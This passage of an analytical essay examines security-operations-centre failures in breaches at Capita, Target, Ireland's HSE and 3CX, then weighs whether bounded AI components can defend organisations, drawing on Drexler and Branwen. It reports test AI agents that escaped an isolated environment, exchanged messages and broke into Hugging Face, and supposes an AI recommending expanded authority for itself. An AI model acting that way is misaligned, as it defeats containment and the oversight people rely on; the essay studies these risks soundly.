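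The provider may also lack the telemetry. In May 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the water company South Staffordshire £963,900. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) traces the attack to September 2020, when someone opened a phishing email's attachment, which installed a program that gave the intruder remote access. The intruder apparently did nothing with that access for 20 months, then used an administrator's account to reach other machines, 20 in all.

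In December 2021, an outside SOC was monitoring only 5% of the company's IT environment, and the company hadn't connected its endpoint telemetry to its SIEM. The company first noticed a problem in July 2022 because its systems were running badly, and its security provider then identified the attack. Data stolen in the attack, including personal data on about 634,000 people, later appeared on the dark web.

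The ICO's *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026) attributes the failure to detect the attack to the narrow monitoring. Wider monitoring would have given the SOC many more chances to notice the intruder, but the SOC might not have recognized the activity. The penalty notice doesn't explain who chose the 5%. Coverage might be this narrow because a customer wants a cheaper contract, or because a provider is waiting for logs that the customer never connects.

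### Urgency lost in the notice

A security provider can find evidence of an attack that its customer then fails to stop. On May 13, 2021, an antivirus provider emailed the security team at Ireland's public health service, the HSE, about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to May 7. According to BornCity's *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*, the security team responded by asking the server team to restart the servers. The attackers launched their ransomware the next day.

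SC Media counts the email as a positive step in an otherwise poor response. The email contained the important facts, but the security team treated them as a maintenance problem. The intruders had already broken into several hospitals by May 13, so a better response that day might have limited the damage but not prevented it.

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues point out that a provider has to convince its contact at the customer that the threat justifies interrupting the business. Yet the playbooks at some managed SOCs do little more than pass alert information to the customer. A notice such as "Unusual login, medium severity" is accurate, but an IT manager can't tell from it that someone may be copying the payroll records at that moment.

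Sometimes the notice doesn't reach the right person at all. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025), the American insurer Ace paid more than $500,000 after a ransomware attack on the staffing company CoWorx in 2024, then sued two of CoWorx's suppliers, including the security provider Trustwave. Ace alleges that Trustwave failed to notify the appropriate people, and that this kept CoWorx from acting in time and greatly increased its losses, according to National Law Review's *Policyholder Plot Twist* (2025). These are one side's claims, not a court's findings.

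A provider can also reassure a customer too soon. In February 2022, a group called Quantum attacked the computers of Medlab, a business that the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs had recently acquired, and threatened to publish stolen data. The security provider StickmanCyber told Australian Clinical Labs that the threat was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had left the network. In June, 86 GB of the stolen data, including health information, appeared on the dark web. The attack affected more than 223,000 people.

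The judge in the resulting privacy case, Halley (2025), in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, found the provider's assessment inadequate for several reasons:

- StickmanCyber monitored only 3 of at least 127 computers affected by the ransomware.
- It reviewed only one firewall log, about four hours after someone first downloaded the ransom demand. Medlab's firewalls kept logs for just one hour.
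- It did only a limited search for ways the attackers might have kept their access.
- It did not investigate how Quantum usually operated, which could have shown whether the group was likely to have stolen data.

The last omission is a failure to weigh the evidence together. The provider found no sign of theft in the small part of the evidence it examined, and treated the threat as a bluff without comparing it with the group's past behavior. The conclusion reached the board as "no exfiltration of data was detected", so the board could not tell how little anyone had checked.

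Halley ruled that the company knew how limited the assessment was and should not have relied on it alone. The court ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million in penalties. The company and the privacy regulator had agreed on the facts and the penalty beforehand, and StickmanCyber was not a party to the case, so the judgment doesn't include the provider's own account.

### Authority that neither side uses

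The Medibank case suggests that two organizations can both be responsible for an alert without either acting on it. Medibank is a large Australian health insurer. In 2022, an intruder obtained a password that a contractor's employee had saved in a browser, much as in the payroll example. The OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024), a court filing by Australia's privacy regulator, alleges that on or around August 24 and 25, Medibank's EDR software sent several alerts to an email address used by the company's security team. According to the filing, the alerts "were not appropriately triaged or escalated by either Medibank or its service provider".

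Medibank didn't begin an incident investigation until October 11, almost seven weeks later. By then, the intruder had copied much or all of the roughly 520 GB that the regulator says left the company. The case concerns the data of about 9.7 million people. The filing doesn't establish why nobody acted. Each side may have expected the other to respond, or both may have misread the alerts. This kind of split can also occur without an outside provider, as the retailer Target had two monitoring teams when attackers broke in. *Landmark privacy penalty* (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) noted that the Medibank case was still in progress in October 2025.

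Australian Clinical Labs' playbooks also did not clearly define who was responsible for what, and some of their steps were for technology that Medlab didn't use. The Medlab IT team leader who first took charge had no training in incident response and had not seen the playbooks before the attack.

Hiring a provider doesn't transfer the customer's legal duty. Halley cited an earlier ruling that a company can't meet a duty to take reasonable steps just by delegating it. Providers may still have to pay under their contracts. In January 2026, an American judge ruled only that a medical practice could pursue contract claims against its IT provider over a data breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northeast Spine Advances Data Breach Suit Against IT Provider* (2026).

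### What a provider can see across many customers

A provider may also see the same attacker at several companies, which no single customer can do. The payroll company can learn little from one upload to an unfamiliar address, but if five customers upload data to that address in a week, the provider has a much stronger reason to investigate.

Suppose a provider has 400 customers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contacting a particular unfamiliar address in a given week for innocent reasons. On average, 0.4 customers would contact that address each week. If the contacts are independent, the chance of five or more customers making one is about 1 in 16,000, so a provider that checks 16,000 such addresses would still get about one false lead a week. The contacts may not be independent, since several customers might start using the same new storage service.

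The provider could also help work out what the attacker wants, because it may already know what followed similar thefts at other customers. It could warn the payroll company without naming those customers.

There is little evidence of how often this works. In the pathology case, a third party alerted a government agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which told the company in June that the data had been published. The case shows the value of information from outside the victim's network, but not that commercial providers routinely supply it.

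A provider's mistake can also affect many customers at once. If an analyst wrongly decides that an address is harmless and suppresses alerts about it everywhere, every customer loses those alerts.

### Deciding in advance who may act

A company and its security provider can resolve unclear authority most directly by agreeing before an attack on what the provider may do. The provider can estimate how likely an alert is to be real, but only the company knows what an interruption would cost. Suppose immediate isolation would prevent $100,000 of damage in a real attack. If isolating a clerk's computer costs $200 in lost work, isolation is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. If isolating the payroll server on payday costs $40,000, the chance must be above 40%. The company could therefore let the provider isolate any clerk's computer at once but require a phone call before it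 isolates the server.

UltraViolet Cyber sells a service in which customers decide what its analysts may contain on their own. Everything else waits for the customer's approval, so the customer still needs someone who can give it at any hour.

A shared asset list could give the provider some of the context it lacks. It could record each machine's owner, its approved remote-access tools and whether the provider may isolate it. The company would have to keep the list current and also tell the provider about travel and planned migrations. Comparing the list with the machines that send logs would expose a gap like South Staffordshire's.

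Contracts can make notices more useful too. *Privacy Act wakeup call*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, recommends clear scopes, evidence-based reporting and service levels. A provider reporting that "no theft was detected" would then have to state how many computers it examined and which hours the logs covered. The Australian regulator also argues that Medibank should have regularly checked the work of whoever reviewed its alerts first.

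The customer needs enough expertise to use such a report. After the Irish attack, the consulting firm PwC reviewed the response for the HSE. It recommended that the HSE keep a managed defense service, agree on service levels with outside responders, and have enough in-house expertise to direct them.

Joint exercises can test all of this together. UltraViolet Cyber's staff attack their customers' systems every quarter and score whether the service prevents, detects or only logs each technique. A fuller exercise would also measure how long the customer takes to read the notice and approve a response. Better detection won't help much if the customer takes five hours to answer an alarm that the provider raised in five minutes.

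There is little direct evidence that these remedies reduce damage. In *Outsourced incident management services*, a qualitative study of seven providers, Reyes Zúñiga (2015) found challenges for both providers and their customers but did not compare remedies. The four-stage process that Kersten, Mulders and colleagues tested at a commercial provider improved analysts' verdicts, but the experiment can't show whether customers would have responded sooner. A useful trial would stage the same attacks at customers with and without pre-agreed actions and compare time to containment and the number of mistaken isolations.

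### AI agents sold by providers

Providers now sell AI agents that take over part of this work. UltraViolet Cyber says AI triages about 90% of its alerts, using only runbooks that its analysts write and review. That figure measures the AI's share of the work, not its accuracy. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

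Such an agent could shorten the delay at night, since it can disable an account without waiting for anyone to read an email. It still needs the customer's permission and needs to know the customer's business. If the payroll clerk logs in from a hotel abroad on payday, an agent that doesn't know about the trip could lock the clerk out before the salaries go through. Elastic could give its agents personnel details and past cases because it was defending its own company. A provider would have to get this information from each customer.

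## Breaches in which alerts fired and the attack went on

A quick response is possible only if somebody, or some software, takes the alert seriously. In the breaches at Capita, Target, Ireland's health service and 3CX, security software raised alerts before the worst damage, and the attack continued anyway. A popular explanation is that nobody connected the alerts to what the attacker wanted. The official inquiries and first-hand accounts mostly point to simpler failures:

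- Nobody looked at the alert in time.
- Somebody looked and misjudged it.
- Somebody judged it correctly, but nobody acted.
- Several people each had part of the evidence, and nobody put it together.

One breach can involve more than one of these.

### Capita: an alert that waited 58 hours

Capita is a British outsourcing company that administers more than 600 pension schemes. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reconstructs the March 2023 attack from Capita's answers and Microsoft's investigation.

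| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 22, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious script |
| March 22, 08:00 | The EDR software raises an alert with the second-highest priority |
| March 22, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with an administrator account for the whole Windows domain |
| March 23, 13:06 | The EDR software detects malware collecting passwords from the first computer's browsers |
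| March 24, 18:07 | The SOC isolates that computer |
| March 29, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out of the network |
| March 31, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware |

The attacker took about 975 GB, including records on more than 6.6 million people. The ICO fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million, down from a proposed £45 million.

The record suggests that the failure in the first 58 hours was simply that nobody looked at the alert in time. Capita's SOC aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but from November 2022 to March 2023 it did so for only 19% to 29% of them. It often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considers three typical for a company of this size. Capita said the SOC was receiving far more alerts than usual. The daily number of alerts at this priority had doubled, but the SOC had been even slower in December and January,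 when it received fewer. It also had no higher-priority alerts open that morning.

The ICO concluded that isolating the computer within an hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to one machine. This is plausible because the attacker took more than four hours to get the administrator account. Capita objected that the EDR software had stopped the script immediately and that the SOC could not disconnect the laptop itself. The ICO replied that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned this, and that the script had run long enough to download two more attack tools.

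The SOC may then have made a second mistake by not checking how far the attack had spread. On March 24, it isolated the computer and told the user to change passwords, and four days later it released the computer after a clean antivirus scan. By then, the attacker was using the administrator account elsewhere. Capita's playbook for this alert required analysts to check for spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone did. The SOC had almost five days between isolating the computer and the start of the data theft. To use that time well, an analyst had to suspect that someone who steals passwords will log in with them, but did not need to know whether the attacker wanted pension records or a ransom.

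### Target: an alert that somebody may have dismissed

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) draws on press reports and outside experts because Target, an American retailer, had not finished its own investigation. The report's timeline is therefore more reliable than its account of who made which decisions.

The attackers apparently entered Target's network on November 12, 2013, after stealing a password from a refrigeration contractor. By November 30, most of Target's tills were running malware that copied customers' card numbers. The attackers then installed another program on a Target server to send the numbers out. Detection software from the security company FireEye reportedly raised an urgent alert, and did so again when the attackers installed updated versions on December 2 and 3. Symantec's antivirus software had flagged the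 same server around November 28.

FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not turned that feature on. The attackers moved the data out over the next two weeks. Target told Congress that it learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it on December 12.

Weiss and Miller (2014) estimate in *The Target Data Breach* that attackers stole about 40 million card numbers and the contact details of up to 70 million customers. Target later reported $292 million in expenses, of which insurance covered $90 million.

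The Senate Commerce Committee staff could not establish why nobody at Target stopped the malware. They suggest employees may have taken the alert for a false positive, since it had the generic name "malware.binary" and the system may have raised many others. Bloomberg Businessweek, one of their main sources, reported that monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If both accounts are right, the Minneapolis team misjudged an alert that Bangalore had handled properly.

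Two products had flagged the same server, and FireEye's software had extracted the addresses to which an unknown program on it was sending data. This was enough to justify an investigation. An analyst who asked why anyone would put such a program on a retailer's server just after Thanksgiving might also have suspected an attempt to steal card numbers. A playbook that required someone to examine any server flagged by two products would probably have exposed the theft.

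### Ireland's health service: four organizations, one attacker

The eight-week attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) began on March 18, 2021, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file. On March 31, antivirus software on that employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software was set to monitor rather than block, and nobody followed up on the detection. PwC's review for the HSE found that the computer's antivirus definitions were more than a year out of date, so the tools must have been fairly easy to recognize.

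On May 7, the attacker reached the HSE's servers, and the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six of them. Again, nobody at the HSE noticed until the antivirus provider sent its first email on May 12. Meanwhile, other organizations on the same network were finding their own evidence of the attack. The review identifies the hospitals only by letter, but the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) names the one that warned the HSE as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin.

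| Organization | Evidence it had | What it concluded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital C | Cobalt Strike alerts, and suspicious activity on a server that checks logins | Low risk, on its security provider's advice | The ransomware ran |
| Beaumont Hospital | Malicious activity linked to two outside addresses | Somebody was attacking it from the HSE | It reset 4,500 passwords, called in specialists and kept the ransomware out |
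| HSE | Its provider's emails, and Beaumont's warning about the two addresses, which belonged to HSE servers | Beaumont was the source of the threat | The ransomware ran |
| Department of Health | A warning from its own security provider | It was under attack | It installed EDR software, which blocked the ransomware on most of its systems |

Hospital C's provider reasoned that the antivirus software had already dealt with the threat. The later investigation found that the software had failed to quarantine the files.

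The HSE's mistake was worse, because it found that the suspicious addresses were its own and still decided that it was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". Comparing dates would have been a good test of that conclusion. The antivirus records showed Cobalt Strike on HSE servers from May 7, and investigators later dated the first break-in at Beaumont to May 11. But the people who looked into Beaumont's warning did not connect it with the provider's emails about those detections.

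The HSE therefore failed to look at its alerts from March 31 to May 12, then misjudged the evidence it saw and failed to connect it. The provider's warnings were correct but led only to scans and restarts, which partly fits the remaining kind of failure. The HSE also had a contract for emergency incident response but didn't use it until the ransomware had run.

The attacker launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on May 14, and the HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain it. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper. By September 21, the HSE had restored 1,075 of 1,087 applications. This depended partly on luck, because the attackers released a decryption key after six days.

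PwC concluded that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as Beaumont and the Department of Health did. This conclusion is better supported than most claims about what might have happened, because all three faced the same attacker in the same week. The comparison is still uneven, because Beaumont already had a suitable security tool in place and the attacker had been inside the HSE for much longer. The HSE had only about 15 full-time cybersecurity posts for more than 70,000 devices, and most of the staff in them had a general IT background.

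### 3CX: a clean scan that proved little

3CX makes software for business phone calls. In March 2023, attackers put malicious code into its official desktop app, which customers received as a normal update. This is called a supply chain attack because the intruder reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of 3CX's app by March 22, and customers began asking about them on 3CX's forum the same day. TechTarget reports that the forum's moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to raise the issue with SentinelOne. Products from Sophos and ESET also flagged the app. On March 29, CrowdStrike and other security companies announced that the app was malicious.

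Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, reports that 3CX had more than 600,000 customer companies and 12 million daily users. Those figures indicate how many people the attack could have reached, not how many it harmed.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes his explanation that the company checked the app on VirusTotal, got "the all clear" and so treated SentinelOne's alert as a false positive. It checked again a few days later and got the same result. By this account, the company clearly investigated the alert but misjudged it. Galea's explanation conflicts with his earlier forum post, reported in ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, which said the issue had reached the company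 on the evening of March 29.

Galea had a point that phone apps often set off false alarms. The mistake was to give the VirusTotal result so much weight. New malicious code inside a genuine app is exactly what many antivirus products would miss. Suppose the alerts had suggested a 5% chance that the app was compromised. If VirusTotal finds nothing in 95% of harmless apps and 80% of newly compromised ones, the clean result lowers the chance to

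0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.2%

The second check added even less, since it ran the same app through the same service. Complaints from customers with different security products were more informative. 3CX could read the whole thread, while a single customer could see only that one program had stopped working.

Automatic blocking worked in this case. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* says the company's software blocked the update almost a day before its researchers worked out why. Customers whose call centers had stopped working were angry, and some overrode the block. Users in the thread that Goodin describes also added exceptions for the app. Palo Alto Networks is advertising its product here, but the customers' reaction is understandable, because to them a correct block of a trusted app looked the same as a mistaken one, such as SentinelOne's isolations of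 February 2026.

### Would simpler measures have been enough?

The table gives a rough judgment of how each organization's attack would have gone with different defenses. None of the organizations could have known this for certain.

| | Tighter playbook | More staff | Automatic blocking or isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capita | Could have exposed the administrator account after March 24 | Probably enough | Probably enough, if it had isolated the computer |
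| Target | Probably enough, if it required someone to examine the server | Unclear, since somebody may have seen the alert | Would have removed that program, but not the attackers |
| HSE | Probably enough, if it had called in outside specialists | Only if the new staff had the right expertise | Probably enough for a time |
| 3CX | Possibly enough | Unlikely to help | Protected customers who left it on |

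At Capita, Target and the HSE, defenders could have limited the damage without working out what the attacker wanted. They could have done much of this with a simple rule that when software detects a known attack tool on a machine, defenders isolate the machine and check where else its accounts have logged in. The Department of Health did little more than this, with outside help, and largely escaped damage.

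Blocking also has limits, because somebody still has to use the time it gains to find the rest of the intrusion. Target's attackers installed several versions of their program in a few days, so they might have replaced a deleted version with one that FireEye's software didn't recognize. Capita's EDR software may have stopped the original script, but it did not remove the tools the script had already downloaded.

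The defenders at 3CX and the HSE did lack a theory of the attacker's route, rather than of the attacker's aim. 3CX assumed that the fault lay with a security vendor, and the HSE assumed that it lay with a hospital. Neither took seriously enough the possibility that its own app or servers were spreading the attack. A playbook can include that possibility. For example, it could forbid 3CX's staff to dismiss an alert about their own app until they had asked the security vendor exactly what behavior its software had detected. Someone has to think of this kind of attack before writing the rule, but following the rule is then a bounded task.

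Capita's SOC might have acted faster if it had realized on March 24 that it was probably dealing with a ransomware group, because it would have had good reason to search the whole network that night. But the ICO reaches almost the same conclusion from the tools alone. It says the EDR software should have raised the alert to the highest priority once it detected QakBot and Cobalt Strike, which often precede ransomware. Someone can make that judgment about intent once, in advance, and turn it into a rule.

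### What the inquiries leave out

Investigators work backward from a breach, so they can easily see which alert mattered. The analysts saw it among many others, and the reports seldom include how many similar alerts the analysts had closed correctly. The ICO received Capita's daily alert counts but redacted them in its published notice, which also omits the share of high-priority alerts that came from real attacks. The Senate staff could only guess that Target's system was "frequently alarming". PwC lists the HSE's missed detections but gives no count of its false alarms.

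Knowing how often similar alerts were false could change how an analyst is judged for dismissing a real one. If a SOC received 1,000 alerts a year like the one at Target, and two came from real attacks, an analyst who dismissed them all would be right 99.8% of the time. An inquiry would examine the two mistakes.

The same numbers can also be used to criticize the organization. At two hours each, checking all 1,000 alerts properly would take one analyst about a year, which would cost far less than Target's $292 million. But a SOC has many types of alert and doesn't know beforehand which type will matter. Checking 50 types this thoroughly would take 50 more analysts.

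Late responses can also seem harmless for a long time. In each of the five months up to the attack, roughly three-quarters of Capita's high-priority alerts waited more than an hour. Presumably few of them were attacks like this one, or Capita would have had more disasters. A manager could have concluded from that record that the target was stricter than necessary. Capita told the ICO that the target was deliberately ambitious.

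It is fairer to judge an organization by what it knew at the time. Capita's managers were already worried about the SOC in September 2022, when improvements were proposed, and the company approved the funding in January 2023. The HSE's board received a presentation on known security weaknesses in November 2020. Criticizing either organization on these grounds doesn't require knowing which alert would turn out to be real. Criticism of 3CX relies more on hindsight, because the company did check, and most apps that pass such a check are harmless.

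### FireEye and the second phone

FireEye, whose software had raised the alerts at Target, discovered an intrusion into its own network in late 2020. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, later described the discovery in interviews. FireEye's employees confirmed each remote login with a code on their phones. Security staff looking at one login noticed that the employee had two phones registered. They called the employee and learned that someone else, an attacker, had registered the second phone.

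The call could have been a playbook step for asking an account's owner about any newly added phone. Anyone with the time and permission to call could have done it without a theory about the attacker. The payroll company's analyst learned just as much by phoning the clerk.

FireEye went on to find that the intruders had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defenses. Its investigators traced the earliest signs of the break-in to a server running Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. They took the program apart and found malicious code in an official update. To find it, they had to accept that the intruders had come in through a trusted supplier, the same kind of explanation that 3CX dismissed in 2023.

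FireEye published its findings on December 13, 2020. SolarWinds had been distributing the malicious updates since March, and up to 18,000 customers had installed one. American officials later said the intruders had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

According to a 2023 report in Wired, the US Justice Department had already noticed in May 2020 that one of its Orion servers was contacting an unfamiliar address. It brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, which was then part of FireEye, and asked SolarWinds for help. SolarWinds found no flaw in the program, and the inquiry tapered off in July. People at FireEye had therefore seen part of the evidence months before the company investigated its own breach. By December, an intruder had entered FireEye's network and stolen its tools, which gave it a strong reason to keep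 investigating until it found the cause.

FireEye's success is also an example chosen in hindsight. Mandia's account doesn't include how often the security staff had called an employee about a new phone and learned that the employee had just bought one.

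## Whether the pipeline shows that defense can be done by bounded components

The way SOCs work suggests an argument about AI:

1. SOCs defend real organizations.
2. They divide the work into bounded parts.
3. AI can do each part.
4. Therefore, AI can defend an organization without any component that pursues an open-ended goal.

An open-ended goal, such as "keep the payroll company safe", has no set end point and leaves the choice of means to whoever pursues it. "Decide whether to escalate this login" is a much narrower job. If the argument works, it is good news, because narrow components are easier to test and switch off. But the three premises support the conclusion only if the parts include all the work the defense depends on.

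### Testing the premises

The first premise is true in a modest sense. SOCs limit the damage from attacks, although Capita and Target both had monitoring staff and still lost millions of people's data. SOCs also get a lot of help from software makers, who fix flaws, and police, who arrest some criminals, and most attackers have limited time and money. SOCs' record is therefore weak evidence about how the same division of work would cope with much more capable attackers.

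For the second premise, the table applies the four tests to each stage as SOCs usually run it.

| Stage | Fixed task? | Limited information? | Limited authority? | Fixed stopping point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running detection rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enrichment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triage of one alert | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only with a set limit on searches |
| Tracing causes in a provenance graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
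| Automated playbooks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing and retiring rules | Partly | No | Yes, if someone else approves the rules | No |
| Investigating a whole intrusion | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Threat hunting | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Judging the attacker's aim | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The second premise holds for roughly the first five rows. The last four mostly fail the tests of information and stopping point, because nobody can say beforehand which records will matter or when the work will be complete. Every stage can still pass the test of authority, because a company can let someone examine all the evidence and recommend a response without letting them change any system.

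The third premise is becoming true quickly. For example, AI helped detect the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, language models were sorting its security records, and correlating the signals they picked out exposed the break-in. Other AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually take days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines instead.

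This is the company's own account of one success, and its staff still handled the response. But it describes work from the lower half of the table during a real attack. The evidence is weaker for hunting without a lead and for judging aims. The main benchmarks also begin after a researcher has chosen the task, so a high score shows only that AI can do a part of the work once somebody has separated it from the rest.

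### Drexler's case for defenses prepared in advance

Drexler makes a more ambitious argument in a section of the 2019 report on superintelligent agents that don't share human values. Drexler expects that AI services could become extremely capable before such agents exist. People could then use the services to build defenses while nobody is opposing them:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks (the red team) and defenses (the blue team).
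2. Defenders deploy what they learn, with more resources than they should need.
3. Surveillance establishes the most that a potentially hostile actor could physically do.
4. Security measures block any threats.

The exercises would be deliberately unequal, to find defenses that win by a wide margin. The simulated physics could favor the attackers, while the defenders would have far greater resources. Drexler argues that none of this requires knowing how to align a general agent, because a set of services can design and run the defenses without being such an agent.

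A SOC does some of this on a small scale when it stages attacks on its own network and writes detection rules for the ones it missed. But it rarely has the two main advantages Drexler describes, because attackers don't wait for it to prepare and it may be as short of staff as Ireland's health service was.

Drexler's section is also mainly about physical security. It mentions computer security briefly, noting that some operating systems have mathematical proofs of their security guarantees. Such a proof would not have stopped the payroll attacker, who logged in with a valid password. Drexler calls the proposal "only an abstract sketch", so the example of SOCs neither confirms nor refutes it.

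In 2023, Drexler clarified that the services model supplements concern about agents rather than replacing it. Dangerous agents might still emerge, perhaps easily. A defense made of services would then have to work against unbounded attackers.

### The work that people do between the parts

People connect the components of today's SOCs, so the SOCs' successes don't show that the components are enough on their own. In the payroll case, the tier 2 analyst phoned the clerk, though no rule or playbook required it. At FireEye, investigators kept looking until they found malicious code in a trusted supplier's update. To test whether the components are enough, a SOC would have to remove the people and stage attacks. Canale's simulation ran this kind of test on one stage, and the software contained about half as many attacks when nobody reviewed the alerts as when people did.

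Supporters of the argument can reply that people often fail to supply this judgment. The alerts at Capita waited for days, and a simple rule would probably have done better. OpenAI reports that on June 27, two weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face, its staff investigated an alert about its test agents but saw no need to stop the test.

They can also reply that another component can coordinate the existing ones. Drexler's model already includes services that coordinate other services. The payroll company could add a component that compares all open and recently closed alerts every hour and reports any that share an account. This would probably have connected Tuesday's password theft with Thursday's login.

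I think this second reply is better, but it depends on somebody noticing what people contribute. The junior analysts in Eindhoven usually relied on memory for an alert's history, so a written description of their job could easily have left that out. A company that automated the job from such a description would lose that knowledge without realizing it.

### Speed and the pull toward agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that only inform people will lose out to agents that act on their own, partly because waiting for people limits speed. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster, which is a form of Amdahl's law. In Branwen's example, a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, so speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed.

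Suppose a response at the payroll company takes 27 minutes of investigation and 3 minutes for approval. Even an instant investigation would make the response only ten times faster. If AI cuts the investigation to one minute, approval takes three of the remaining four minutes. Removing the person who approves becomes more tempting as the AI improves. Attackers add to the pressure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

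But a fast response doesn't require an open-ended goal. The fixed playbook at QNET took 26 seconds to isolate a computer. Removing an approval step gives a component more authority, but its task, information and stopping point can stay the same.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose which data to examine and how long to spend on a problem. The evidence from security is mixed. On APTInvestBench, the best model found most of its evidence through its own searches. On ALERT-BENCH, a much older model missed more attacks when it chose each search based on the last result than when it used the simplest method. In both tests, the agents chose their own steps but worked on a task set by someone else. A SOC can therefore get some of the benefit Branwen describes without giving an agent an open-ended goal.

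Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does harm. A SOC sees few real attacks, and it can't keep shutting down the payroll server to teach an agent that doing so is a mistake.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI asked for the best plan may count itself among the available resources. For example, the payroll company might ask an AI how to respond faster, and the AI might recommend letting it isolate any machine without approval. This could be good advice, but the company should not let the component decide whether to expand its own authority.

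### When bounded parts act as one system

Narrow components can also together serve a goal nobody intended. Suppose the payroll company tunes all its components to reduce open alerts. The rule-writing agent adds more exceptions, the triage agent closes more cases, and the playbook accepts weaker evidence that an email is clean. Each component stays within its limits, but together they work toward an empty queue, even if that means missing attacks.

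Drexler argues that a system of agents need not behave like a single agent with one goal, and that competing components can check each other. This shows that companies can avoid building a system that behaves like a single agent, but not that every company will. Drexler's report lists the conditions for preventing emergent agent-like behavior as a subject for further study.

Checks between components work only if the components are reasonably independent. Tsegai and colleagues cite research in which AI agents conformed to each other's earlier answers, and early errors spread through a shared record. This is one reason AIDA's Adversary can't see the Strategist's private reasoning.

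The limits also have to hold in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate test exercises and ran in an environment meant to isolate them, so on paper they nearly passed all four tests. They still exchanged messages and broke into another company. A SOC's agents need separate credentials with few permissions, because written instructions alone won't contain them. The SOC should also test the whole system, for instance by staging attacks and counting how many reach a person.

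### Attackers who search for gaps

An attacker can choose whichever route the components cover worst. Suppose there are 50 routes into the payroll company, and its defenses have an independent 95% chance of blocking each one. An attacker who tries one route at random has a 5% chance of getting in, but an attacker who can try all 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The attacker's advantage depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the attempt raises an alert and the SOC responds, the attacker may get only one try. But an attacker who buys the same security products can practice against them at home, failing as often as necessary without alerting the SOC.

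Canale's simulation contained a gap of this kind. Attackers who copied unusually large amounts of data but left traces in only one log escaped the pipelines until Canale added a baseline for each account, database table and hour. That narrow component closed a known gap, but the recommended pipeline still missed most attacks of the types held out from tuning.

Red-team exercises can find some gaps before an attacker does, which is the strongest practical reason to take Drexler's first step seriously. They work less well against routes the red team hasn't imagined. Giving one component all the evidence doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Azarafrooz's full-log reader missed half the reworded attacks.

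### Bounded authority and bounded reasoning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of limit as one. Bounded authority restricts what a component may do, and bounded reasoning restricts what it may consider. A SOC can choose them separately:

| | Considers one step | Considers the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| **May only recommend** | A triage agent that adds a note to one alert | A reviewer that assesses the attacker's aim |
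| **May act** | A playbook that isolates a computer | An autonomous defender |

The reviewer in the top right could read the payslip email, reports from other victims, and the records of the password theft, the login and the upload. It might estimate a 30% chance that the attacker plans to divert salaries and recommend halting the next payroll run. A manager would then decide whether to halt it. The reviewer needs broad knowledge and has to weigh the evidence together, but it can't halt anything itself. Its task can also be fairly specific. It would list the aims that fit the evidence, estimate their probabilities, and suggest what would distinguish them.

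This design keeps the integrated judgment that the narrow stages lack, without letting an agent do whatever it thinks will protect the company. Its main weakness is that advice can influence a decision almost as much as authority does.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how the agent's verdicts influence analysts' judgments at Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 reported emails. Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and others did not. Bono deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong.

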